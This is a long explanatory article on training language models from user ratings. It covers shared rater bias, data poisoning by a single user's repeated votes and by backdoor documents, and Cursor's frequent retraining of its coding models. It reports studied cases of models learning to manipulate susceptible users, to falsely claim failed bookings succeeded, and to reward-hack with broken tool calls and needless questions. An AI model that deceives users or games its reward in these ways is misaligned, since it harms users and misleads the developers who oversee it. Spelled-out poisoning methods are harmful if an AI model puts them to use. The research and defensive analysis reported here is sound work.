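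The method also assumes that, within a topic, the chance of a rating depends only on whether the answer was good. This assumption might fail if, for example, experienced users asked harder questions and also rated more often. Ratings alone can't show whether it holds, so the paper recommends comparing the estimate with a small set of answers whose quality people have judged separately. The method also counts every thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer, so it would not correct for raters' shared taste for flattery.

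### Measurements that can move the estimate

A developer can avoid self-selection by asking for ratings after randomly chosen conversations, as long as most of the people asked respond. If 400 people respond and 80% of them rate the answer as good, the 95% confidence interval is about four percentage points either way. That estimate is more useful than one from thousands of voluntary ratings with an unknown bias.

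Requesting ratings at random does not remove a taste that raters share. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to rate one of four versions of an assistant, all using the same model with different instructions. Half the participants discussed policy questions with the assistant and half used it for feedback on emails. In a separate test where a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants nevertheless found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

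They may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy, since the instructions changed both. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones, so more sycophancy did not reliably raise ratings.

Judgements from outside the user group can correct for a taste the users share. In the example with a true value of 48% and a vote of 52%, the developer could ask experts to judge a random sample of the same comparisons, then subtract the average gap between the users' votes and the experts' verdicts from the 52%. If experts and users disagree on 20% of comparisons, measuring the gap to within two points takes about 1,900 expert judgements. Measuring the quality equally precisely without user votes would take about 2,400, so a million votes would save the experts only about a fifth of their work. The experts must also be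 free of the bias. If it affects only one group of users, ratings from people who usually disagree may help.

The third option is to wait for the outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. A classifier flagged conversations in which the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a break-up message for the user to send. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so much less often when the classifier detected signs, often including regret, that they had acted on the assistant's words or moral judgements in ways that weren't their own.

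The raters chose to rate these conversations, and the data don't show how they would have rated different answers. A bias in raw ratings also doesn't necessarily carry over to the final model. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, this had little effect on such behaviour.

Delayed outcomes help only if they reveal the harm. In the same data, conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still received more thumbs-up than average, and most of these people expressed no regret. Return visits are easier to record but have a similar weakness. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta's chatbot a week or two later. Training on hearts still produced the goodbyes.

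## One user's repeated votes on a language model

Votes can mislead a developer when many users share a taste, but one user may also be able to change a model by repeatedly voting for the same false claim. Developers had some reason to doubt this, because a chatbot's users can only ask questions and rate the answers, and a few hundred ratings are a tiny part of what a large service collects. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study first posted that July, tested whether ordinary feedback dilutes such votes.

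### 200 hostile votes among 2,000

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. The ratings on 200 of these favoured a false claim, simulating feedback from a single hostile user. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback and represented ordinary users' feedback.

In one experiment the votes supported claims about an invented animal called a wag. In another they supported false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and in a third they favoured computer code that switched off a standard security check. The researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions, which offered a sound answer and a false or insecure one, and with open-ended questions. These are the shares of false or insecure answers:

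| Subject of the 200 votes | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, in two versions of the experiment | No clear effect |
| False news | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the 51% means the votes removed the model's preference for the truth without creating a preference for the false claim, whereas 65% and 80.7% are clear preferences. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed anything wrong.

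For false news, the effect became statistically significant with 100 hostile votes. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, so that only about 1% of the data was hostile, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The open-ended results were much weaker for invented facts and news. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them hostile, the model reverted to its original answers when it had no options to choose from. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to encourage, possibly because the model could already write it. That result is also the most worrying in practice, since people usually ask a coding assistant to write code rather than choose between two options.

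The training method mattered too. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model chose the false claims in 11% of multiple-choice trials and gave them in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to KTO, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 51% or 65%. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests that this preference may carry over only partly to what the model writes.

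Both models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, and commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. The study therefore doesn't show that one person could do the same to ChatGPT, but it does show that dilution alone is a poor defence.

### Why unrelated feedback doesn't cancel the votes

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which lists how the error on that example changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The total change to the parameters is the sum of these adjustments.

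Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first controls how strongly it favours the false claim about wags, and the second controls how formal its answers are. Each hostile vote pushes by (1, 0). An ordinary vote about style pushes by (0, 1) or (0, −1). With 200 hostile votes, 1,000 votes for formal answers and 800 against, the total is

200 × (1, 0) + 1,000 × (0, 1) + 800 × (0, −1) = (200, 200).

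Another 10,000 votes about style could change the second number a great deal, but the first would still be 200, because the two kinds of vote are orthogonal, meaning that they push in unrelated directions. Only votes that oppose the claim can cancel the hostile ones. If 150 honest users saw the claim about wags and rejected it, they would contribute (−150, 0) and reduce the first number to 50. But honest users have no reason to ask about an animal that doesn't exist.

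In a real model, unrelated votes overlap slightly. If each ordinary vote pushed the first parameter by 0.1 in a random direction, 10,000 of them would typically add up to a push of 10, because random pushes mostly cancel. But if ordinary feedback generally rewarded truthfulness and each vote pushed against the false claim by just 0.01, 10,000 votes would cancel 100 hostile ones. Dilution can therefore work, but only if ordinary feedback opposes the claim on average.

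Training programs usually average the gradients in a small batch of examples before each step, but this doesn't solve the problem. Hillel and colleagues used batches of 33. With 2,000 examples, including 200 hostile votes, one pass through the data takes about 61 steps, and each batch contains 3.3 hostile votes on average. With 20,000 examples and the same 200 hostile votes, the average falls to 0.33 per batch, but there are ten times as many steps, so the total push is the same.

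The size of the combined push follows a familiar formula. If m gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ (1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal), the squared length of their sum is

m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

times the squared length of one. The bracket is the design effect. For 200 votes, the sum is about 14 times as long as one gradient if ρ is 0, 65 times if it is 0.1, and 200 times if it is 1. A statistician treats high correlation as a reason to discount repeated votes, whereas ordinary training responds to it with a larger change.

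*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) gives the two extremes of this formula and argues that neural networks learn general patterns because similar examples reinforce each other. When Chatterjee shuffled the labels of a quarter or half of a set of handwritten digits, a small network learned the correctly labelled digits first, because they pushed its weights in similar directions and the wrongly labelled ones didn't. A network can therefore learn the general pattern despite many scattered mistakes. But if one user makes the same "mistake" 200 times, those examples reinforce each other as the correctly labelled digits did.

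The addition is only approximate, because gradients change during training and each new vote has less effect once the model already favours the claim. Hillel and colleagues offer orthogonality as a hypothesis and did not measure the gradients, but it fits their finding that the number of hostile votes mattered more than their share.

### Number or share

A larger study reached the same conclusion about hostile documents in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents meant to teach each model a backdoor, a hidden rule to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but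 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage that teaches a model how to respond to users. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many hostile examples an attack needed. These attackers could write both the requests and the answers, so they had more power than a user who only votes. Ordinary text also almost never contains the secret phrase, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the rule.

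The effect of repeated data also depends on how much other data the model is trained on and when the repeats appear. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages such as book extracts and invented biographies into training data, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the same passages less well when the surrounding data grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens (pieces of words). Smaller models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and remembered more if the passages came in the last quarter. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The effect of a burst of votes might therefore fade if the developer retrains the model often, unless the user keeps sending them.

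The hostile share of the data can also matter when a developer trains a model until it fits the whole data set as well as possible. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that, under standard smoothness assumptions, a small hostile share ε moves the best-fitting parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The size of the movement also depends on how strongly the ordinary data constrain the parameters.

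A one-parameter example makes this clearer. Let x be how strongly the model favours a false claim. Ordinary feedback gives an error of hx²/2, where h measures how strongly that feedback opposes any movement, and hostile feedback gives an error of −x. Averaging the two in proportion to their shares and finding the minimum gives

x = ε / [(1 − ε)h].

If 1% of the feedback is hostile and h is 1, then x is about 0.01. If the same 1% is hostile but h is 0.01 because ordinary feedback hardly concerns the claim, then x is about 1. Adding more ordinary feedback reduces ε, but if that feedback is about other subjects, it also reduces the average h, which can leave x unchanged. A developer should therefore compare the hostile votes with other votes on the same matter rather than with the whole log.

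### A susceptible 2%

A small group can change a model without anyone repeating a vote or meaning harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, another small open model, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them, while the others preferred sensible advice.

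Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% did little to prevent this, because it mostly taught the model how to answer users who weren't susceptible.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, because the trained model scored about the same as the original. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded,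 but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how common such people are or how they would vote in practice. But counting each user only once wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, because 2% of a million users is 20,000 people, each voting sincerely.

### Trust per message and trust per user

Researchers at Meta tested another use of user identities while working on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot the company opened to the public in 2022. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether a developer should decide which feedback to trust by judging each message separately or by looking at everything a user has sent.

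Judging the whole user should help because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose a checking model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 60% of a troll's. One disagreement makes it three times as likely that the user is a troll, which isn't enough to act on. If the model disagrees with six of a user's ten labels, the odds rise by a factor of

(0.6/0.2)⁶ × (0.4/0.8)⁴ ≈ 46,

provided the checks are independent for each type of user.

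The researchers trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe messages on 200 labelled messages, about ten from each user. Half of the simulated users were trolls. To check the labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the labels in the rest. They could then remove suspicious messages, remove every message from suspicious users, or do both. In the table, ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while "gaslight trolls" sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe.

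| Method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true identities | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best against ordinary trolls. Removing whole users was worse than removing single messages, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. When everyone was honest, the filters raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6%.

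No method did better than standard training against gaslight trolls. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of their difficult messages, so a checking model had little chance of learning that the labels were wrong. A user who votes for claims about an invented animal creates a similar problem, because no other users' votes show that the claims are false.

Ju and colleagues also tried to find low-quality messages in 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. A method that combined each message's score with the average score of the user's other messages did better than one that used only the message's own score. This supports pooling evidence by user, but the scores described what people wrote to the chatbot, not how accurately they rated its answers.

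### How far user-level weighting would help

The weakness in the MIT experiment was that 200 votes from one user counted as 200 examples. A cap of one vote per user would reduce their total weight to 1, and the 1/k weights from the spam example would reduce it to 5.9. Both are far below the 100 votes at which Hillel and colleagues found a significant effect. To reach a total weight of 100, the user would need 100 accounts under the cap, or about 17 accounts with 200 votes each under the 1/k rule. As in the spam case, the developer would then have to link those accounts.

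This arithmetic assumes that a vote's effect is proportional to its weight, which may not be exactly true. Many training programs rescale each update, so votes with very small weights could have a disproportionately large effect.

A recent test in a real product used much gentler weights. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, trained the part of OPPO's phone assistant that suggests questions when someone opens it. The assistant has more than 150 million monthly users. The researchers sorted them by how active they were and gave each group's feedback a weight of

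w = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5,

with click rates in percentage points. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A group that clicks on 2% of suggestions when the average is 1% gets a weight of about 0.77.

In an A/B test, adding these weights raised the overall click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%. The rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85% among users who had clicked less than average in the past and stayed at about 2% among the others, so reducing the influence of active users didn't seem to make the product worse for them. The evidence is less certain than one might expect from millions of displayed suggestions, because the overall increase would not be statistically significant if the design effect were above about 7.5.

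Shi and colleagues wanted to balance honest users and didn't test hostile ones. Since no weight falls below 0.5, 200 hostile votes from one user would still count as at least 100. Protecting against repeated votes requires a weight that keeps falling as one person sends more.

Some methods instead compare users with one another. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and then taking the median. If four raters give a claim values of −1, −1, −0.9 and −0.8 and a fifth gives it 200, the mean is about 39 but the median is −0.9. Their proof that the method performs well requires enough suitable ratings from every person, which are hard to get when chatbot users all ask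 about different things. With k raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible result.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a trust value for each rater while it learns what the raters prefer. The method raises the trust value of raters who usually agree with the emerging consensus and reverses the ratings of those who consistently disagree. It needs a reliable majority, and when only one person has rated a subject, that person is the majority.

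Trust scores can also exclude honest people. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) compared several ways of weighting users who jointly train a model, with five honest users and two malicious ones. An older method, FoolsGold, suppressed both malicious users but gave one honest user a weight of almost zero in most rounds. Another, Multi-Krum, sometimes gave the malicious users as much weight as the honest ones. The paper's own method separated the two groups, but the test had only seven users, far fewer than a public service has.

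Differential privacy can limit the influence of one user's ratings without identifying hostile users. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to all of a user's ratings together. Changing those ratings can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 1 and the trained model would otherwise have a 5% chance of favouring a false claim, one user's ratings could raise that chance to about 14% at most. The guarantee covers the ratings but not the questions and answers being rated, which a hostile user can also influence. It also weakens quickly when one person controls several accounts. With ten accounts, the maximum multiplier is e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε is 1.

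## Cursor's coding models: retraining on user behaviour every few hours

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, was updating one of its models on users' reactions as often as every five hours. That schedule left very little time for capping votes, linking accounts or comparing users.

Cursor first trained this way with Tab, a small model that suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types. Each accepted or rejected suggestion serves as a reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by a team that built an open version of the method, reports over 400 million requests a day, or about 83 million in five hours. These represent far fewer than 83 million independent opinions, since one programmer may see hundreds of suggestions in a day, many in the same file. The labels can also be crude. In RLinf's version, a suggestion counts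 as rejected if the user hasn't pressed the Tab key within ten seconds, even if the user has only looked away.

Cursor extended the method to Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, reading a project, running commands and editing files. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this as the reason for extending the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026).

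### From a reaction to a new version

Each round has four steps:

1. The editor records what users do after Composer answers, and Cursor turns these records into rewards. One batch covers billions of tokens.
2. A training program calculates how to change the model's weights, and applies the changes.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of programming tasks from its own engineers' work, to look for significant regressions.
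4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and its users supply the next batch.

Cursor has not published the full reward. Part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular answer. Heule and Katz describe two such signs in *Continually improving our agent harness*, a post about how Cursor tests the software around its models. One is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message. Moving on to another feature suggests the user was satisfied, while pasting in an error report suggests the opposite.

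Cursor retrains quickly because it wants the feedback to be on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is about to be updated. Suppose half of Composer's edits contain too many comments, users delete them, and an update cuts the share to a tenth. Training on the old batch again would keep discouraging comments as if half the edits still had too many, and the model might end up writing too few. Jackson and colleagues give such overshooting as one reason to avoid old data.

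A developer can reweight old feedback to match the new model, but this discards much of the evidence. Suppose the old model asked a question before editing in 1% of cases and the new model does so in 20%. In 10,000 old records, the 100 with a question would each need a weight of 20, and the other 9,900 a weight of about 0.81. Kish's formula for unequal weights gives an effective sample size of about 2,150. A long coding session contains thousands of such choices and their weights multiply, so the loss can be far greater.

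Feedback from real users is also noisier than feedback from a simulation. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer, explained that in a simulation the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts cancels out the difficulty of the task. A real user makes a request once and sees one attempt, so a poor answer and a hard task can look the same. Cursor therefore needs large batches. Cassano said the method was still inefficient and can only improve a model that is already good enough for people to use.

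### The A/B test of Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits persisted rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't give confidence intervals, the number of users or the length of the tests, and they don't say whether Cursor assigned versions by user, conversation or request.

Cursor also doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of messages were dissatisfied before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, whereas a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%. The three improvements may also not be independent, since people who wait less may complain less about the same code.

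The missing details could affect whether the improvement is distinguishable from chance. Suppose 80% of edits persisted under the old version and the increase was relative, so 81.8% persisted under the new one. Suppose also that each version made 40,000 edits, spread evenly over 2,000 programmers, 400 repositories (stores of a project's code) and 40 working hours, and that programmers account for 10% of the variance, repositories for 5% and hours for 1%.

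| Dependence counted | Design effect | 95% interval for the increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Programmer | 2.9 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Programmer and repository | 7.9 | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| Programmer, repository and hour | 17.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 |

Differences between hours account for the least variance but widen the interval the most, because 1,000 edits share each hour. The last two rows assume that repositories and hours affect the two versions differently, for example because only the new version relies on a search tool that failed on Tuesday afternoon. Anything that affects both versions equally cancels out, as the effect of popular ads did at Facebook. If Cursor assigned versions by conversation, each programmer would probably use both, and much of the dependence between one person's edits would cancel too. Cursor could check this with a cluster bootstrap,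 provided it resampled the same units it had randomly assigned to versions.

Assigning model versions by programmer creates a different problem, because two colleagues with different versions may work on the same files, and one version's edits can disappear when the other rewrites them.

### What five hours of users have in common

A five-hour batch that starts at 9 a.m. in Beijing ends at 2 p.m. In summer, those hours are 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. in New York and 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. in London. The batch will contain many reactions from people at work in Asia and few from Europe, and the update then goes to all users.

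Weighting can correct part of this. If a region has 25% of a day's users but supplies only 5% of a batch, giving its reactions more weight restores its share but reduces the effective sample size by nearly half. Weighting can't help when everyone in a region is asleep, because the batch then contains no reactions from that region.

Large customers are another source of dependence. Suppose one customer sends a share s of the reactions in a batch, and any two of its reactions have correlation ρ. These related pairs make up s² of all pairs, so even if every other reaction is independent, the effective sample size cannot exceed

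1/(s²ρ).

If a bank sends 10% of the reactions, and ρ = 0.05 because its programmers follow the same house rules, the limit is 2,000 independent reactions. Even a batch of a million reactions would provide no more evidence than that.

An outage can affect every user at once, which makes s equal to 1. The limit is then 500, even if ρ is only 0.002. Cursor labels some of these failures. Heule and Katz describe an error category for outages at outside suppliers, such as a web search service. But the label is attached only to the failed search, and the user's irritated message may arrive ten minutes later without one.

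Cursor can't tell from one batch how much of the feedback reflects the hour when it was collected, and comparing that batch with the next mixes the effect of time with the effect of the update. Keeping a random group of users on an older version would help here too, because a bad hour raises complaints in that group as well.

### Each batch starts from the last one

An unusual batch also affects the batches after it. Suppose Composer should ask a question before 20% of its edits, and each update moves it a quarter of the way towards the rate that looks best in the latest batch. One odd batch in which 40% looks best moves the rate from 20% to 25%. If 20% looks best in every later batch, the next three versions ask questions before 23.8%, 22.8% and 22.1% of their edits, so some of the error remains fifteen hours later.

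In this example, the errors of successive versions have a correlation φ of 0.75. When the correlation fades steadily like this, an average over n versions is about as precise as one over

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent versions. A hundred versions, or three weeks of updates, are worth about 14. Jackson and colleagues include a chart of Composer's training score over successive versions, and a steady rise on such a chart is much less than a separate confirmation for every point.

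The error fades only if later users' behaviour corrects it. As in the earlier example of short and long answers, users who dislike the change may instead switch to another model, which is easy because Cursor's editor offers models from several companies.

### Checking after every batch

Frequent updates also mean frequent tests. Suppose a developer compares the rate of dissatisfied replies in each batch with the usual rate, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the batches are independent and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

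1 − 0.95^k.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over the five checks in a day and 83% over the 34 in a week. Over a month, a false alarm is practically certain. Heule and Katz write that Cursor calculates normal error rates separately for each tool and each model, so many alarms may run at once. If there were 10 tools and 20 models, testing every combination at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms at each check. Heule and Katz don't say what threshold Cursor uses.

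A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of checks. With 34 checks a week, each would use a threshold of about 0.15%, and the chance of a false alarm during the week would stay below 5%. However, a change would have to be about 1.6 times as large to be significant, and the developer would have to know the number of checks in advance.

Retesting the combined data after each new batch makes the false-alarm rate rise more slowly, because successive totals overlap. The rate still reaches about 14% after five equally spaced tests and 25% after twenty, and it keeps rising for as long as the tests continue.

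Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often someone looks and whenever they decide to stop. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose 10% of replies are normally dissatisfied, and the developer wants to notice a rise to 12%. The developer starts with an imaginary pound and multiplies it by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2 after each dissatisfied reply and by 0.88/0.90 = 0.978 after each of the others. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

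0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 1,

so the bets are fair. A result called Ville's inequality puts the chance that such a stake ever reaches £20 at no more than 1 in 20, even if the betting never ends. The developer can therefore check after every reply and raise an alarm at £20.

If the rate has risen to 12%, the stake takes about 1,400 independent replies on average to reach the alarm level. If it has risen only to 10.5%, the stake tends to shrink and may never reach that level. The developer can also test for smaller changes by splitting the first pound among several bets, but this slows the detection of larger ones.

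These tests correct for repeated looking but not for dependence between replies. The bet is fair only if each reply has a 10% chance of being dissatisfied, whatever the earlier replies were. But someone who has just complained is much more likely to complain again. Seventeen dissatisfied replies in a row multiply the stake by 22, so one programmer with a stubborn bug could trigger the alarm. Placing one bet per programmer avoids this, though a bad hour that affects many programmers could still trigger the alarm.

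Repeated tests can also miss real declines. If Cursor's tests can't reliably detect a drop of less than one point on CursorBench, a version that is 0.3 points worse will usually pass. Thirty-four such updates in a week would lower the score by about ten points without any single drop looking significant. As with the spam filters, it helps to compare each version with an old one as well as with its predecessor.

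### Two errors that repeated across users

During training, a model can learn to earn high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, attempts with valid calls often received a bad reward, while those with invalid calls received none. Making the punished attempts less likely makes everything else more likely, including invalid calls, so Composer began producing invalid calls on difficult tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

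Discarding the records of tasks with broken calls also distorts the measured success rate. Suppose Composer attempts 1,000 hard tasks, ruins 400 of them with broken calls, and succeeds at half of the rest. The success rate in the remaining records is 50%, but the true rate is 30%. Removing sessions that an outage disrupted can cause the same distortion, and is safe only if the model's behaviour can't affect which sessions the developer removes.

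In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A question can be useful when a request is ambiguous, but it also left the user no code to reject. Because of what Cursor calls a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of answers with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

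Neither fault depended on particular users. Thousands of unconnected users at different companies could each have received an unnecessary question, and every record would have lacked the same penalty. This error has the same effect as a bias shared by many raters, but it came from Cursor's scoring rule.

### What real users and tests can catch

Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, but argues that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". Jackson and colleagues add that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want.

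In both of Cursor's examples, users may well have been annoyed, but the reward left out the broken tool calls and failed to penalise the needless questions. Cursor noticed the fall in edits because it was monitoring a figure outside the reward. Real users make such discoveries possible, since a simulated user might have answered the questions without complaint. But someone has to monitor the right figure, and customers put up with the fault until it is found.

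The A/B measures could even have rewarded the second exploit. Suppose Composer receives 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard, and that 90% of easy edits and 50% of hard edits persist. If it edits every time, 74 of 100 edits persist. If it asks a question instead on 20 of the hard requests, 64 of 80 edits persist. The share of edits that persist rises from 74% to 80%, but users get ten fewer lasting edits. The published table doesn't include the share of requests that led to an edit, so we can't rule out a small effect like this. Counting lasting edits per request would avoid the problem.

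An advantage of regression tests is that users' reactions don't determine the correct answers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, so a model that kept asking questions should do badly. A separate test measures over-eager editing with questions that call for no change to the code, so a model that edits too little could do well on it. Cursor also tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, which might reveal unnecessary questions if the scoring penalises them.

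CursorBench comes from one company's engineers. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about training at Cursor, Robinson (2026) says that most of the benchmark's tasks come from Cursor's own codebase. The tasks therefore form one cluster. Cursor runs the whole set several times, but this reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. A fault that appears only in old banking software could go undetected in every run.

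Models can also exploit tests. Robinson reports that coding agents found answers to public tests in the projects' version history and in copies online. Cursor now removes the history before those tests and limits which websites the agent can reach.

An A/B test covers a much wider range of projects, but it runs for a limited time and misses harm that appears later. Code with a security flaw can stay in a project for months because nobody notices it, and the code counts as a success throughout.

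### Slower feedback since March

Cursor's later accounts put less emphasis on rapid updates. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and giving it a written hint at the point where it went wrong. Robinson describes a slower route for user feedback, in which Cursor classifies the weaknesses that ratings and comments reveal, then uses them to design tests and harder training tasks.

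With this route, 500 complaints about one fault can lead to a single entry on a list, so repetition matters less. But repetition can return at the next step if one complaint serves as the template for 1,000 synthetic tasks.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes that model, which the two companies trained together, as the most capable one they offer. The training data for the earlier Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor that recorded how programmers worked with agents. But the announcements of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 don't mention updates every few hours, so it is unclear whether Cursor still updates its models that often.

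In March, users typically reacted within an hour of an edit, but Cassano expected the interval between updates to grow as agents worked for longer without supervision. Each update would then include feedback from more time zones, and each reaction would concern a finished piece of work, but there would be fewer reactions.

Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A model that serves only one bank should learn that bank's house rules, so treating all the bank's reactions as a single cluster would be a mistake. The evidence would still be limited if the model also had to suit people who joined later. At ρ = 0.1, a team of twelve programmers can supply the equivalent of at most 120 independent reactions, however long they use the model.

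## A small agent retrained each night on one user's reactions

An assistant that serves only one person, like a model built for one bank, can treat its user's taste as the target. But the person's reactions may be a poor guide to whether each task succeeded, and an assistant that retrains on them every night can repeat one misunderstanding for weeks. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small agents through 127 runs of up to a year to see when such training helps and when it harms.

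The agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the main model unchanged.

### From a day's work to a night's training

Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day had the same cycle:

1. The agent attempts 30 shopping requests. An attempt ends when the agent buys something or has taken 15 steps.
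2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt.
3. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
4. At night, a program trains the adapter to imitate the lessons, and replays the 150 most recent training examples.
5. The next morning, the agent takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests.

The agent learned the simple skill of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of correct lessons, it bought something 99% of the time, in about three steps, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A run "collapsed" when the agent stopped buying.

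Kongsilp first compared these judges:

| Judge | What it relies on | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's explicit praise or complaint, read without error | 42 |
| The agent | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The agent, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

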